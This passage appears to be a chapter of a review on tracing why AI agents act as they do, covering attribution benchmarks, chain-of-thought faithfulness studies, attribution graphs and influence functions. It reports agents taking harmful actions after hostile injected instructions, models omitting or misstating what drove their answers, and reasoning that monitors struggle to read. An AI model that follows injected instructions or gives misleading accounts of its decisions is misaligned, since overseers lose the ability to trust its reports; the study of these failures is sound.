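Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, assembled 1,351 histories from simulated tasks, many of which expose the agent to hostile instructions. In each history, one piece is labelled as the root cause of the final action. A language model proposed these labels and people reviewed them. The researchers then measured how often two simple methods ranked the labelled piece first:

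| Final action | Histories scored | Step-by-step gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Harmful action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing something harmful | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The refusals concern dangerous requests, such as running a tool with malicious instructions, so the 15.4% may not apply to an agent that turns down a return. The order number in the late-parcel example suggests one possible reason the method does best on ordinary tasks, though this is conjecture. An early message that reveals what the conversation is about makes almost any later action more probable, so it gets a large gain. That gain makes the method more accurate when the labelled cause is the user's request, but less accurate when the cause is hostile text later in the conversation.

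Both methods did worse when other pieces lay between the labelled cause and the action. For harmful actions, leave-one-out ranked the right piece first in 85% of the cases where it came immediately before the action and in 37% of the others. For ordinary tasks, the figures were 100% and 12%, though the 100% was almost automatic because there were only two pieces to choose from. Distance could matter so much because, as in the crackling headphones example, later messages carry the rule's effect forward, so deleting the rule itself changes little. A service agent's rules normally come at the start of its context, so they are nearly always far from the action.

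Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories have other plausible explanations. Their design also requires every action to have exactly one root cause, which is a strong assumption.

### One action, several sources

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues drop that assumption in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026). Their benchmark, A3Bench, gives a system the history, the action and a question about the action. The correct source depends on the question.

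In one of their examples, an airline customer wants to cancel a flight she booked by mistake. She gives her reservation number, 3RK2T9. The agent asks for her reason, summarises the cancellation and asks her to reply "yes". She does, and the agent cancels the booking. If an auditor asks which policy requirement governed the cancellation, the source is a clause in the system prompt that tells the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before it changes any booking. The agent's summary and the customer's "yes" are intermediate steps that connect the clause to the action. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the source is the customer's message, and the clause is irrelevant.

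Neither source explains why she was entitled to a full refund. She had said she booked only about ten hours earlier, so the relevant rule would be one about cancelling soon after booking. An action can therefore rest on more than one policy rule, such as one that grants the refund and another that sets the procedure for paying it.

A3Bench contains 1,396 questions of four kinds:

- Policy basis (354 questions): which rule governed the action?
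- Parameter provenance (355): where did a value in the action, such as an address, come from?
- Failure propagation (345): how did an earlier failure lead to the action?
- Unsafe behaviour (342): what led the agent to do something harmful?

The first three kinds use simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. The fourth uses AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which files and messages contain hostile instructions. GPT-4.1 was the agent for 1,141 of the questions, and Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, was the agent for the rest. GPT-4.1 typically acted after 23 steps, and the source was five steps before the action.

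A language model, GPT-5.6, proposed the correct answers, and people checked and refined them. Two reviewers both examined 109 of the questions and agreed on 97.2% of them. Across the whole set, at least one reviewer flagged 246 questions because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers settled these by discussion. In one of the paper's examples, a customer gives an email address that isn't in the system, the lookup fails, she gives another address, and the agent searches again. The benchmark treats the failed lookup as the source of the second search, but the customer's mistake is an equally plausible source.

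### Small models as stand-ins

Liu and colleagues find the sources using three small open models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters each, as stand-ins for the original model. The method requires no access to the original, so it also works for a company that rents its model.

Each stand-in reads the history, followed by a choice between the recorded action and an alternative that depends on the question. If the question is where an address came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that address. The software then computes how strongly the choice reacts to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token of the history. This sensitivity, a, is combined with R, the similarity between the token and the question:

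token score = a · e^(R/τ)

The setting τ determines how much the similarity counts. At 0.1, which worked best for two of the stand-ins, a token whose similarity is 0.2 higher gets 7.4 times the weight. At 1, the best value for the third, it gets 1.2 times the weight. The software adds up the scores of the tokens in a step and divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens, which reduces the advantage of long steps. If all three stand-ins rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a model with 4 billion parameters chooses among the steps that at least one stand-in ranked in its top three.

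On the 1,041 questions that the researchers kept for the final test, this system named the correct source 64.5% of the time. The best commercial model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole history and answered directly, and it reached 60.4%. The averages hide very large differences between the kinds of question:

| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
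| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

On policy questions, Sonnet often chose a general description of the agent's job instead of the clause that governed the action. The small models had trouble with values that appear several times. In one conversation, the agent found the zip code 77242 in an old order, then used it to correct another order and later to update the customer's account. The small models traced the zip code in the account update to the corrected order, while Sonnet correctly traced it to the old one. Based on these results, a shop would use the small models to find the rule behind the headphones refusal and Sonnet to find where the 35 days came from.

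The small models' overall lead is less certain than the gap on policy questions. The 95% intervals overlap, at 61.2% to 67.8% for the small models and 57.3% to 63.6% for Sonnet. On the 839 test questions that no reviewer had flagged, the small models still led, with 70.4% against Sonnet's 67.9%. But if each kind of question counts equally, Sonnet leads on those 839 questions, with 66.4% against 65.0%.

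The 85.9% also calls for caution, because the method may do less well with a rule like the 30-day limit, which determines what the customer can have. For policy questions, the alternative action is to "defer the target action and continue satisfying any required policy preconditions". That wording suits a clause that requires a "yes" first, and both policy cases that the paper sets out in full depend on such a clause.

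### The basis in the record and the cause in the model

A3Bench scores whether a system finds the documentary basis of an action in the visible record. Liu and colleagues call this "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation". They add that the results should support, not replace, human judgement in important audits.

In the flight example, the clause requires a "yes" and the agent obtained one, so the clause is the benchmark's correct answer. That answer would be the same even if the agent would have asked for confirmation without the clause, which is possible because its training text contained many assistants who confirm before they cancel something. An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent followed a valid procedure can accept the benchmark's answer, but the airline would learn little from it about what will happen if it rewrites the clause.

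One of the paper's results shows how much the two questions differ. When Qwen3.5-9B was the agent, the researchers could also use it to look for sources. Two models from IBM's Granite family were much less likely to reproduce Qwen's actions, yet they ranked the sources better than Qwen did. This is useful to a shop that can't access its supplier's model. But if a model that would have acted differently is better at finding the source, the ranking probably reflects how well the texts fit together more than what influenced the original agent.

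The same distinction matters for the poor results of Qian's step-by-step gains on A3Bench. The method ranked the correct source first for 26%, 6.5% or 0.1% of the questions, depending on the stand-in model, compared with 32% to 45% for leave-one-out. The comparison puts Qian's method at a disadvantage, because it did not receive the question and ran on small models instead of the agent's own. It is also designed to find whatever made the action more probable, so a mismatch with the documentary answer doesn't prove that it found the wrong cause. The mismatch does show that the method is a poor way to look up a rule.

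In the flight case, the airline could test the clause's influence directly by replaying the conversation repeatedly, with and without the clause, up to the point where the agent asked for confirmation, and comparing how often the agent asks. Stopping there avoids using recorded customer replies that no longer fit what the agent says.

### Following the agent's own notes

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that starts from a user's complaint. A language model first describes how the agent's behavior differed from what the user expected. It then reads the trace backwards from the final answer to find the earliest step that introduced the difference. It relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning, which often names a source with a phrase like "According to the KB" (knowledge base).

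Their main example shows how a rule the agent reads early can misdirect every later step. An employee asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent reads a procedure that requires a special review only above $50,000, although the company had lowered this limit to $25,000 two months earlier. It therefore searches for the consultant's contract and never looks for the purchasing policy. The database returns flags showing that this supplier requires a review and that approval is pending, but the procedure doesn't mention these fields for smaller invoices, and the agent ignores them. Every tool works without an error. No one notices the mistake until the company's auditors object to the payment.

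TRACE correctly identifies the outdated procedure and gives it a score of 0.85. The paper describes this as 85% of the responsibility, but a language model wrote the number and nobody measured an effect. The other steps' scores add up to 0.40, which brings the total to 1.25, so the scores can't be shares of a whole.

On 60 invented failures, TRACE identified the correct step 72.7% of the time. No whole number of cases out of 60 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several runs or exclude some cases. On ten complex failures with 14 or 15 steps, TRACE was 40% accurate. A version that judged each step separately was 20% accurate, because a faulty rule leaves signs of the error in many later steps, and each can look like the source when judged alone.

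These tests favour a method that relies on the agent's stated reasoning. Zhao and colleagues built the traces around known faults, and in the invoice example the agent explicitly cites the procedure that misled it. A real agent's stated reasoning may leave out what influenced the agent, and TRACE's first stage would then have little evidence to use.

The second stage depends less on the agent's account. It opens the procedure, searches for the current policy and compares their dates and limits before it recommends a correction. It chose both the right file and the right kind of change in 82% of cases, and it often did so even when the first stage had blamed the wrong step. For the invoice, the company could correct the limit to $25,000 and run the agent again on the original request. If the agent then sends the invoice for review, the company has causal evidence about the procedure that it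 could not have got from the trace.

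## Can the agent say why it answered as it did?

A customer who wants to know why the agent refused her headphones will probably ask it. The agent will give her a fluent explanation whether or not that explanation is true. If the model wrote a chain of thought, the shop may also have that in its records. Both are self-explanations, but only the chain of thought could have affected the refusal, because the model wrote it before refusing.

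### An account on request

When the customer asks "Why did you refuse?", the software sends the model the conversation so far, ending with her question. The model has no separate memory of writing the refusal. It reads the transcript and generates new text, as it would for any other question. The software samples this text too, so she may get a different explanation if she asks twice.

The model is still in a better position to explain the refusal than a stranger reading the transcript. In an ordinary language model, the numbers the network computes for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If the software sends exactly the same context again, the same model therefore recomputes the internal state behind the refusal, apart from small rounding differences. But its explanation may not describe what in that state made a refusal likely. The model learned to explain from texts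 written by people, in which shops refuse returns because of their return policies, so it may cite a policy even if something else led to the refusal.

Some chat software drops the chain of thought or the retrieved articles from earlier turns to save space, so the model has to explain a decision without the text that led to it. If the supplier has updated the model since the refusal, the new version computes different numbers even from an identical transcript, and it is explaining a decision it didn't make.

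In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether a model can name the document that mattered most to its decision. Llama-3.1-70B was given yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, each with about nine passages from the web. It had to name the passage whose removal would change its decision the most. Its choice agreed with the leave-one-out measurement on only 26% of 200 questions.

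Guessing among nine passages would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance. The measured effects may also be noisy. All the passages together moved this model's probability of answering "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so the largest effect may often have been only slightly larger than the next. A returns article with a rule the model couldn't have known might give a clearer result. Until someone shows that it does, a shop shouldn't rely on the agent to name the article that decided a refusal.

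Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, studied both kinds of self-explanation in one experiment. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models included one expected item, here Einstein, in more than 99% of their lists. The researchers then wrote a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had produced it, telling it to leave Einstein out. The stated reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. They used 50 questions of this kind and ran each one 100 times per model and type of reason:

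| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme | Inserted reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The inserted sentences changed most of the lists, so a chain of thought can affect an answer. But when asked, the models seldom named the inserted reason. They gave other explanations, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

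Hao and colleagues conclude that models conceal the inserted reason's influence, but "conceal" suggests more intention than the experiment can show. They also counted strictly, including an account only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The paper is inconsistent about whether they asked for an account only when the item was missing or after all 30,000 altered runs. If they asked after every run, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission that hadn't happened, and its 35% could correspond to as much as 63% of the real omissions. The 1% for Qwen3-8B would hardly change.

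### Planting a clue

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by adding a hint to a question. When the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Something similar could happen in the hospital case, where the returns article allowed exceptions "in special circumstances". Suppose the agent's memory contains a note that the customer has returned four items this year. The agent refuses her return with the note and accepts it without, but its reasoning discusses only whether a week in hospital is a special circumstance. Staff who read that reasoning would rewrite the clause on special circumstances and leave the note in place.

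Much of the recent debate starts from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic. The study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

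Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five of the hints add text to the question, and these produced 10,276 switches to the suggested answer. The sixth only lists the suggested option first, and it rarely worked. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

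| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
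| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the switched answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better. The two lowest rates in the table should worry a company that runs a service agent, because the agent's context is full of earlier answers and customers' opinions about what they are owed. These are more like the first two hints than like a leaked answer key.

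The figures depend heavily on the judging method. On the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the same texts. The second method counts any phrase like "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text might mention the professor and then support the same option on seemingly independent grounds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is an acknowledgement. The method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the second method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates span 12.9 points.

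Even the same model can get very different results in two studies. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have counted more responses as acknowledgements, and the supplier may have updated the model between the studies. He also compared single runs, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

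Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints, though less often. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalization ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's test, so a low score on that test does not mean that most of a model's everyday reasoning is unfaithful.

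### Is reasoning false if it leaves something out?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short account of a network's computation has to leave most of it out. In the hospital case, the agent might have weighed the hospital stay as its reasoning describes and also been affected by the note, in which case its account would be accurate but incomplete.

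Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint from a professor, an answer key in attached data, or black squares marking the suggested option. When the models switched answers, at least 80% of their reasoning texts were unfaithful by the usual criterion. Zaman and Srivastava then examined such texts in four other ways.

The researchers first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Next, they adjusted the model's weights so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether it still gave the same answer without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.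 The criterion is generous, since one such step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful.

The third test used up to 128 sampled answers per question to calculate the probability that at least one of k reasoning texts mentions the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this probability was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, more attempts hardly raised the probability.

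Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the hint shapes the reasoning every time, even though only some of the texts mention it. The rise alone can't show this, because more attempts can never lower the chance of at least one mention. If each text independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't settle the matter for a single case, and rely more on the differences between hints. But those differences could also arise if the chance per text is close to zero for some hints. A shop has only one stored chain of thought for the disputed refusal, and with a 13% chance per text, that one would probably not mention the hint.

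The fourth test, causal mediation analysis, is the most informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the reasoning text. Applied to the hospital case, the two quantities are:

direct effect = P(refusal | note, reasoning written without the note) − P(refusal | no note, reasoning written without the note)

indirect effect = P(refusal | no note, reasoning written with the note) − P(refusal | no note, reasoning written without the note)

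Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent refuses with probability 0.20 when the note is absent from the context and the reasoning was written without it. Adding the note but keeping that reasoning raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.45, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving the note out but inserting the reasoning the agent wrote when it could see the note raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.40. This inserted reasoning makes a refusal more likely even though it never mentions the note. In it, the agent may have argued that one week in hospital doesn't account for the whole delay, an argument it might not have made for a customer with fewer returns.

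In cases where the reasoning didn't mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint had an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. With the answer key, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a model that takes the answer and then argues for it. Two bigger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, also showed indirect effects in several settings. For Qwen3-32B with the answer key, the indirect effect was negative, meaning its reasoning worked against the hint.

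These results show that a chain of thought can help produce the answer even when it does not mention the hint. One weakness is that the language model used to judge whether the reasoning mentioned a hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

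The difference between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning, however, matters much less to the customer with four returns than to the researchers. The argument about the length of her hospital stay may well have contributed to the refusal, but she would still not learn that the agent treats customers with fewer returns differently, which is probably what she would complain about.

### Do self-explanations help people predict the agent?

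An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes usefulness from faithfulness and plausibility, and defines it as helping people reach a goal, such as deciding when to rely on a model. Another goal is predicting what the agent would do in a slightly different case. If the agent says it refused a return because 35 days is more than 30, staff should be able to predict that it would accept one on day 29.

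Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, for example whether an employee with a certain salary and commute would soon leave a company, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a description that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

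gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of descriptions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides. Chains of thought and explanations requested along with the answer led to the same conclusion.

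In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A customer-service equivalent would be an agent that cites the 30-day limit to one customer and waives it for another who differs in a way the explanation didn't mention.

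Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They interpret this drop as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and they may be right. But the unrelated model's explanations were nearly as useful, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the case rather than from access to what happened inside the model. An updated model may therefore still give a useful account of why the old model refused.

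All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, though the results come from a single subject area.

The evidence is less encouraging when the behaviour is odd. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real users' conversations for unexpected responses and found their causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. When they trained models to explain such behaviour in words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

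Training models to answer yes or no to the question "Would this edit have changed your response?" worked better, but the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had just read the transcript. The researchers also trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had privileged knowledge of itself. The conflict with Mayne and colleagues may come from the choice of cases. Any competent explainer would mention salary as a plausible influence on whether an employee leaves, whereas Karvonen and colleagues selected responses that nobody expected. Customers, too, probably complain more often about surprising answers than about predictable ones.

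Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model doesn't need it to predict how an edit would change its answer, because they can make the edit and see the result. In one of their cases, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The cause was a line in the system prompt that told it to reply with "NO other text", and without that line the model reported that the file was missing. Such an investigation typically took 5 to 15 edits and cost one or two dollars.

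### When the supplier hides the reasoning

A shop that rents its model can store only the reasoning the supplier returns, which may be the full text, a summary or nothing. Hao and colleagues left commercial models out of their experiment because those models' reasoning text wasn't publicly accessible.

Young searched for words related to the hint in the models' reasoning and, separately, in their final answers. Averaged over the 12 models, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but his prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer to that request need not mention the hint. Whatever the cause, a company that receives only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

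A summary of the reasoning is harder to interpret because it can leave out even more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full reasoning mentions the memory note in 70% of the cases where it mattered, and the summary keeps three out of four of those mentions. The company will see the note in only about half of the cases where it mattered. If the note isn't mentioned, it could have had no effect, or either the reasoning or the summary could have omitted it. The trace should therefore record whether a stored reasoning text is the original or a summary.

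Full access to a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow the decision. For *Think Before You Lie* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of another model, Gemma 27B, about whether to recommend honesty or deception, cutting off each text just before it revealed the decision. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, even after nearly 1,000 words of deliberation. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing.

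A company can still run the hint test without seeing the agent's reasoning. It can replay the hospital case with and without the memory note, ask the agent each time to explain its decision, and count the refusals. If refusals rise sharply with the note but the explanations never mention it, the company knows not to pass those explanations on to customers.

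## Can an answer be traced inside the model or to its training data?

In the first set of invented reruns, the agent still refused 70 of 100 returns when neither the article nor the system prompt contained a return limit. Those refusals probably came from the model's parametric knowledge. Reruns can show that this knowledge has an effect, but not how the network turns it into a refusal or which training text it came from. Researchers study the first by examining the network's calculations, and the second by searching or analysing the training text.

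### A readable copy of the model

The artificial neurons that make up a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so inspecting them one by one explains little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic gets around this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to produce one particular token.

The researchers first train a second network to imitate part of the model. Each layer of a language model normally has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and another component, which processes the information at each token. The second network imitates only the latter. They train it to reproduce that component's output while using as few of its own units as possible. These units, called features, often respond to something people can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the idea of a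 sport. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest of these networks had 30 million features.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the original components. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, but a copy that differs from the original so often can't explain individual answers. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study, by fixing the attention at the original model's values and adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output for that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

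The graph shows how the active features, the prompt's tokens and these corrections influence one another and the next token. The strength of an arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to that feature's input. Suppose a feature that makes the model write "30" in the headphones reply had these sources:

| Source (invented) | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
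|---|---|---|---|
| "30" in the system prompt | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "30" in the returns article | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Feature for shops' return policies | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The model's general knowledge of shops would appear in the last row, as a learned connection between return policies and the number 30. The first two rows would help show which copy of the limit the model used when either was enough, which removing text could not settle. They would not predict the effect of a deletion, because the graph keeps attention fixed. If staff deleted the line in the system prompt, the model would probably pay more attention to the article.

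Nobody has published such a graph for a service agent's refusal. In the closest example in Ameisen's paper, the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the name of any sport. Another runs from Jordan's name to features related to basketball. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path.

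Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so software keeps only the most influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. People then have to label the remaining features and group similar ones.

The copy may work differently from the original model, so the researchers test its graph on the original. They reverse a feature's activity and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For pairs of features, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a correlation of 0.72. In a broader comparison, a change had reasonably similar effects in the copy and the original one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

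### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. People usually learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. The model instead uses several paths in parallel. One path works only on the last digits, where features for a 6 and a 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate that the sum is near 92, and combining this estimate with the last digit gives 95.

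The interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, with only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave a less neat result, 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a 2 at the end.

Anthropic's researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method, including the carried 1, but the graph shows a different calculation. This is stronger evidence that a model can misdescribe its own reasoning than a hint missing from a chain of thought, because the researchers had an independent account of the calculation and had tested it. It is still only one task, and a model might describe its use of a written return rule more accurately than its arithmetic.

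The researchers judge that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even these graphs describe only part of the mechanism. Several known causes of failure would matter when explaining a refusal.

One limitation is that the graph treats attention as fixed. If a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model found it. For the headphones, a graph might identify the system prompt as the source of "30" without showing why the model attended to the prompt instead of the article.

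Another problem is that nothing in the graph explains the corrections. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for harmful software, and the model refused. Almost everything above the scrambled words in the graph was a correction, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

The graph also leaves out features that stayed inactive. In the hospital case, the agent may have refused because nothing activated its knowledge of medical exceptions. To find such an inactive feature, researchers would have to compare the case with a similar one in which the agent accepted the return.

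### Newer ways of looking inside

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs so that they also explain attention in terms of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, ACC++, which identifies the signals that cause an attention component to connect two tokens. ACC++ uses a single pass through the original model, which avoids the risk that a replacement model works differently. If it works on long prompts, it would be well suited to explaining why the agent used one copy of the 30-day limit and not the other.

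In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers use the lens to identify what a model is ready to put into words at any point, whether or not it does. They report that the model can name this content when asked, hold it deliberately and use it for intermediate reasoning steps that it never writes down.

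With access to the model, an investigator could check whether the idea of a return limit was present in this form before the agent wrote "Unfortunately". If it was, that would be evidence that the agent had processed the limit before refusing, though an intervention would still be needed to show that the limit affected the answer. A failure to find it would prove little, because a habit of refusing late returns, learned from thousands of shops, could easily be automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by contrasting the thoughts people can describe with the automatic activity they can't. The same distinction might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes its arithmetic, but that is a conjecture.

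### Finding the same words in the training text

One way to trace an answer to its training data is to search that data for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches a model's training text for passages that appear word for word in the model's output. The tool was possible because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training text. It can show that a model may have been trained on a particular sentence, which is useful if someone suspects that the model has copied a document.

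A match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. The phrase "within 30 days of delivery" must appear on many shops' websites, and the search would find those pages even if the agent had copied the phrase from the returns article in its context. Deleting any one of those pages before training would probably not have changed the answer, since many others contain the phrase. The search can also miss text that influenced the answer. The model would learn the same rule from a page saying that customers have "thirty days" to send something back, but the search wouldn't match that wording to the reply.

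Tracing a stated return limit to the training data provides weak source attribution. The matching sentence may come from another shop's terms, which don't support a claim about this shop.

### Estimating what a training example changed

The causal question is how the answer would have differed if the model had never seen a particular example. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

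Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its average error over n examples becomes as small as possible. Leaving out one example z would move that best setting slightly. The estimated change in an output f is

change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

∇L(z) describes how the error on the example changes with each parameter, and ∇f describes how the output changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the average error curves around the trained parameter values, and therefore how far the parameters would move.

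A toy model with a single parameter shows how this works. It predicts a shop's return limit as the average of ten training examples, nine with 30 days and one with 60, so it predicts 33. If we define the error on an example as half the squared difference, H is 1 and ∇L(z) is the prediction minus the example. The estimates are then:

| Example left out | Estimated new prediction | Actual new prediction |
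|---|---|---|
| One shop with 30 days | 33 + (33 − 30)/10 = 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The shop with 60 days | 33 + (33 − 60)/10 = 30.3 | 30.0 |

The 60-day shop has nine times the estimated influence of any other shop, even though its limit is the furthest from the prediction and a search for similar text would rank it last.

The estimate is good here because the model is simple. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Madsen and colleagues also cite work showing that the estimates can be brittle for networks as complex as language models. Another method, TracIn, avoids H by tracking the effect of examples during training.

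Even perfect estimates might not give a satisfying explanation of the number 30. If a million pages taught the model that shops accept returns for 30 days, each page has almost no influence, even though together they matter a lot. This is the same redundancy as between the article and the system prompt, on a much larger scale. It would make more sense to estimate the effect of removing all the pages about return policies than to search for a single responsible page.

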